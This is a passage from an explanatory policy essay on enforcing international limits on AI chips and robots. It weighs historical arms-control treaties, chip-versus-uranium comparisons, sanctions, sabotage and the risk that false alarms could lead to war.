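American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention because they made fertilisers and plastics, not nerve gas, and wanted to avoid restrictions on their exports. Armies also gave up little, because gas is not very effective against troops with masks and protective suits. AI chips, by contrast, are the main product of the companies that a treaty would restrict, and armies want more of them.

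The Wassenaar Arrangement, a 42-country list of sensitive goods that hardly covers robots, requires the least of its members. They can export without one another's permission and face no penalty for ignoring the list. Under its predecessor, which restricted Western sales to the Soviet bloc, any member could block another's exports. Adding items to the Wassenaar list requires Russia's agreement, so since Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States and several allies have added controls on chipmaking tools and other technology through their own laws.

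Unlike these agreements, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set the kind of cap that Plan A proposes, with a share for each country. It fixed the battleship fleets of Britain, the United States and Japan at a ratio of 5:5:3. The limit held for more than a decade, partly because battleships take years to build and are hard to hide. But the navies competed instead by building cruisers, whose number the treaty did not limit. Japan resented its smaller share and left at the end of 1936. The negotiators of a robot cap would also have to deal with a country that considers its share humiliating and companies that design machines just outside the definition.

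### Chips, robots and uranium

Supporters of a chip treaty often compare AI chips to enriched uranium, because both are hard to make and essential to the dangerous thing. The comparison works much better for chips than for robots:

| | Highly enriched uranium | AI chips | Humanoid robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can make it | A little over a dozen countries have enrichment plants | Almost entirely TSMC's factories, with ASML's machines | Dozens of companies, mostly Chinese |
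| Amount that worries inspectors | About 25 kg of uranium-235, enough for one bomb | Falls as algorithms improve | Depends on the feared harm |
| Civilian demand | Very small | Enormous | Small but growing fast |
| How long it lasts | Practically for ever | A few years of heavy use | Unknown; prototypes need frequent repairs |

Advanced chips have fewer makers than enriched uranium does, so governments could control new supplies more tightly. Chips also wear out, so a country that left the treaty with a secret stock would have to replace it, whereas stolen uranium would still work decades later.

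The comparison between AI chips and uranium is weakest on how much of each is dangerous. The amount of uranium a bomb needs is fixed by physics, so inspectors have used roughly the same figure for decades, but a limit on chips that was safe in 2025 may not be safe in 2028. Civilian demand also makes chips harder to restrict. Hardly anyone outside a navy or a research reactor needs highly enriched uranium, while a cap on AI chips would affect most large companies.

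Robots have almost none of the features that make uranium suitable for control by treaty. A dangerous humanoid needs no scarce ingredient that a harmless one lacks, and a country cut off from foreign robots could start making simple ones fairly quickly. A treaty on general-purpose robots would be more like an agreement on cars or aircraft, in which governments set common safety rules without expecting to keep the technology from anyone.

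### Punishing a breach

A government that discovered cheating would probably try trade penalties first, such as tariffs or sanctions. These need wide support, which the violator's allies can block. The 2015 deal with Iran was designed to prevent this by letting any one of the main participants restore United Nations sanctions, with no country able to veto the decision. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, but Russia and China, two of Iran's most important partners, called it invalid and ignored the restored sanctions. If the violator were China or the United States, even fewer countries would be willing to give up their trade with it.

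Sanctions also take time to work. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon almost four years after leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave its opponents time to respond. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need about eight years to exceed the training limit in *A Narrow Path*, but it could exceed MIRI's in about three days, far too soon for sanctions to work. A low limit like MIRI's therefore needs a much faster response as well as much better inspectors.

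Cutting off supplies is a more targeted penalty. If the other members doubled their computing power every year, a violator that could get no new chips would see its computing power relative to theirs fall by three quarters in two years, even if none of its chips broke. China could lose access to foreign chipmaking machines and memory, and the United States could lose Chinese magnets and rare earths. But both countries are spending heavily to end their dependence on these imports, so the threat will be weaker in ten years than it is now. Cutting off supplies would also do little against a country that already had enough chips to build something dangerous.

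MIRI's draft would allow members to sabotage or even attack illegal AI projects, normally only after milder measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rivals would do this even without a treaty, a situation they call "mutual assured AI malfunction". A state that seemed close to dominating the world through AI would face spying and cyberattacks on its training runs, and then perhaps strikes on its data centres. The threat of such attacks might deter it from trying.

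Past sabotage has achieved little more than delay. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have made, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. Sabotage also requires knowing where the target is, so it would be most useful against the largest data centres, which inspectors can already see, and least useful against the hidden sites that a treaty is most likely to miss.

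Plan A relies instead on the threat that both sides would destroy the data centres built under the deal. This threat is more believable than a nuclear one, because destroying an empty data centre need not kill anyone.

### How threats could cause a war

The same fact makes the threat more dangerous. Governments have held back from using nuclear weapons partly because the consequences would be so terrible, and they might be less careful with a weapon that destroys only machines. The country attacked might not see the strike as limited either. An American missile that hit a data centre in China would still be an attack on a nuclear power.

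A mistake could be enough to start such a conflict. Evidence of cheating would often be ambiguous, for example an unexplained load on the power grid or a gap in the records of a chip factory. Suppose there was a 5% chance each year that a false alarm led to an attack. Over ten years, the chance of at least one would be:

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

The 5% is only an illustration, but a treaty meant to last for decades would need a much lower rate. Davidson fears that a rival could eventually reach superintelligence within days of breaking the deal. If so, the pressure to act quickly would grow over time, and a government might attack before it had good evidence of a violation.

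Attacks can also end the inspections that a treaty depends on. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor led Saddam Hussein to start a more determined nuclear programme in secret. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended its cooperation with the international inspectors, who then knew less about its uranium. A country whose data centres were attacked would probably put the next ones underground.

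A treaty could make these outcomes less likely by starting with steps that governments can undo, such as Plan A's software halt for chips in monitored data centres. If the alarm was false, the operators could switch the chips back on and would lose perhaps a few days of work. The incident channel announced in September 2026 could also help, because officials could use it to ask about a suspicious site before acting. Economic officials had already discussed early warnings of AI threats that month, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

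Even a halt would do more damage as economies came to rely on AI. In 2030 it might interrupt research and office work. By the late 2030s in Plan A's scenario, AI would be running factories and most people would live on the dividend, so stopping the chips for a week could do as much harm as a severe trade embargo. Each government would then be more reluctant to use the switch in response to a real violation, and more afraid that the other might use it as a weapon.
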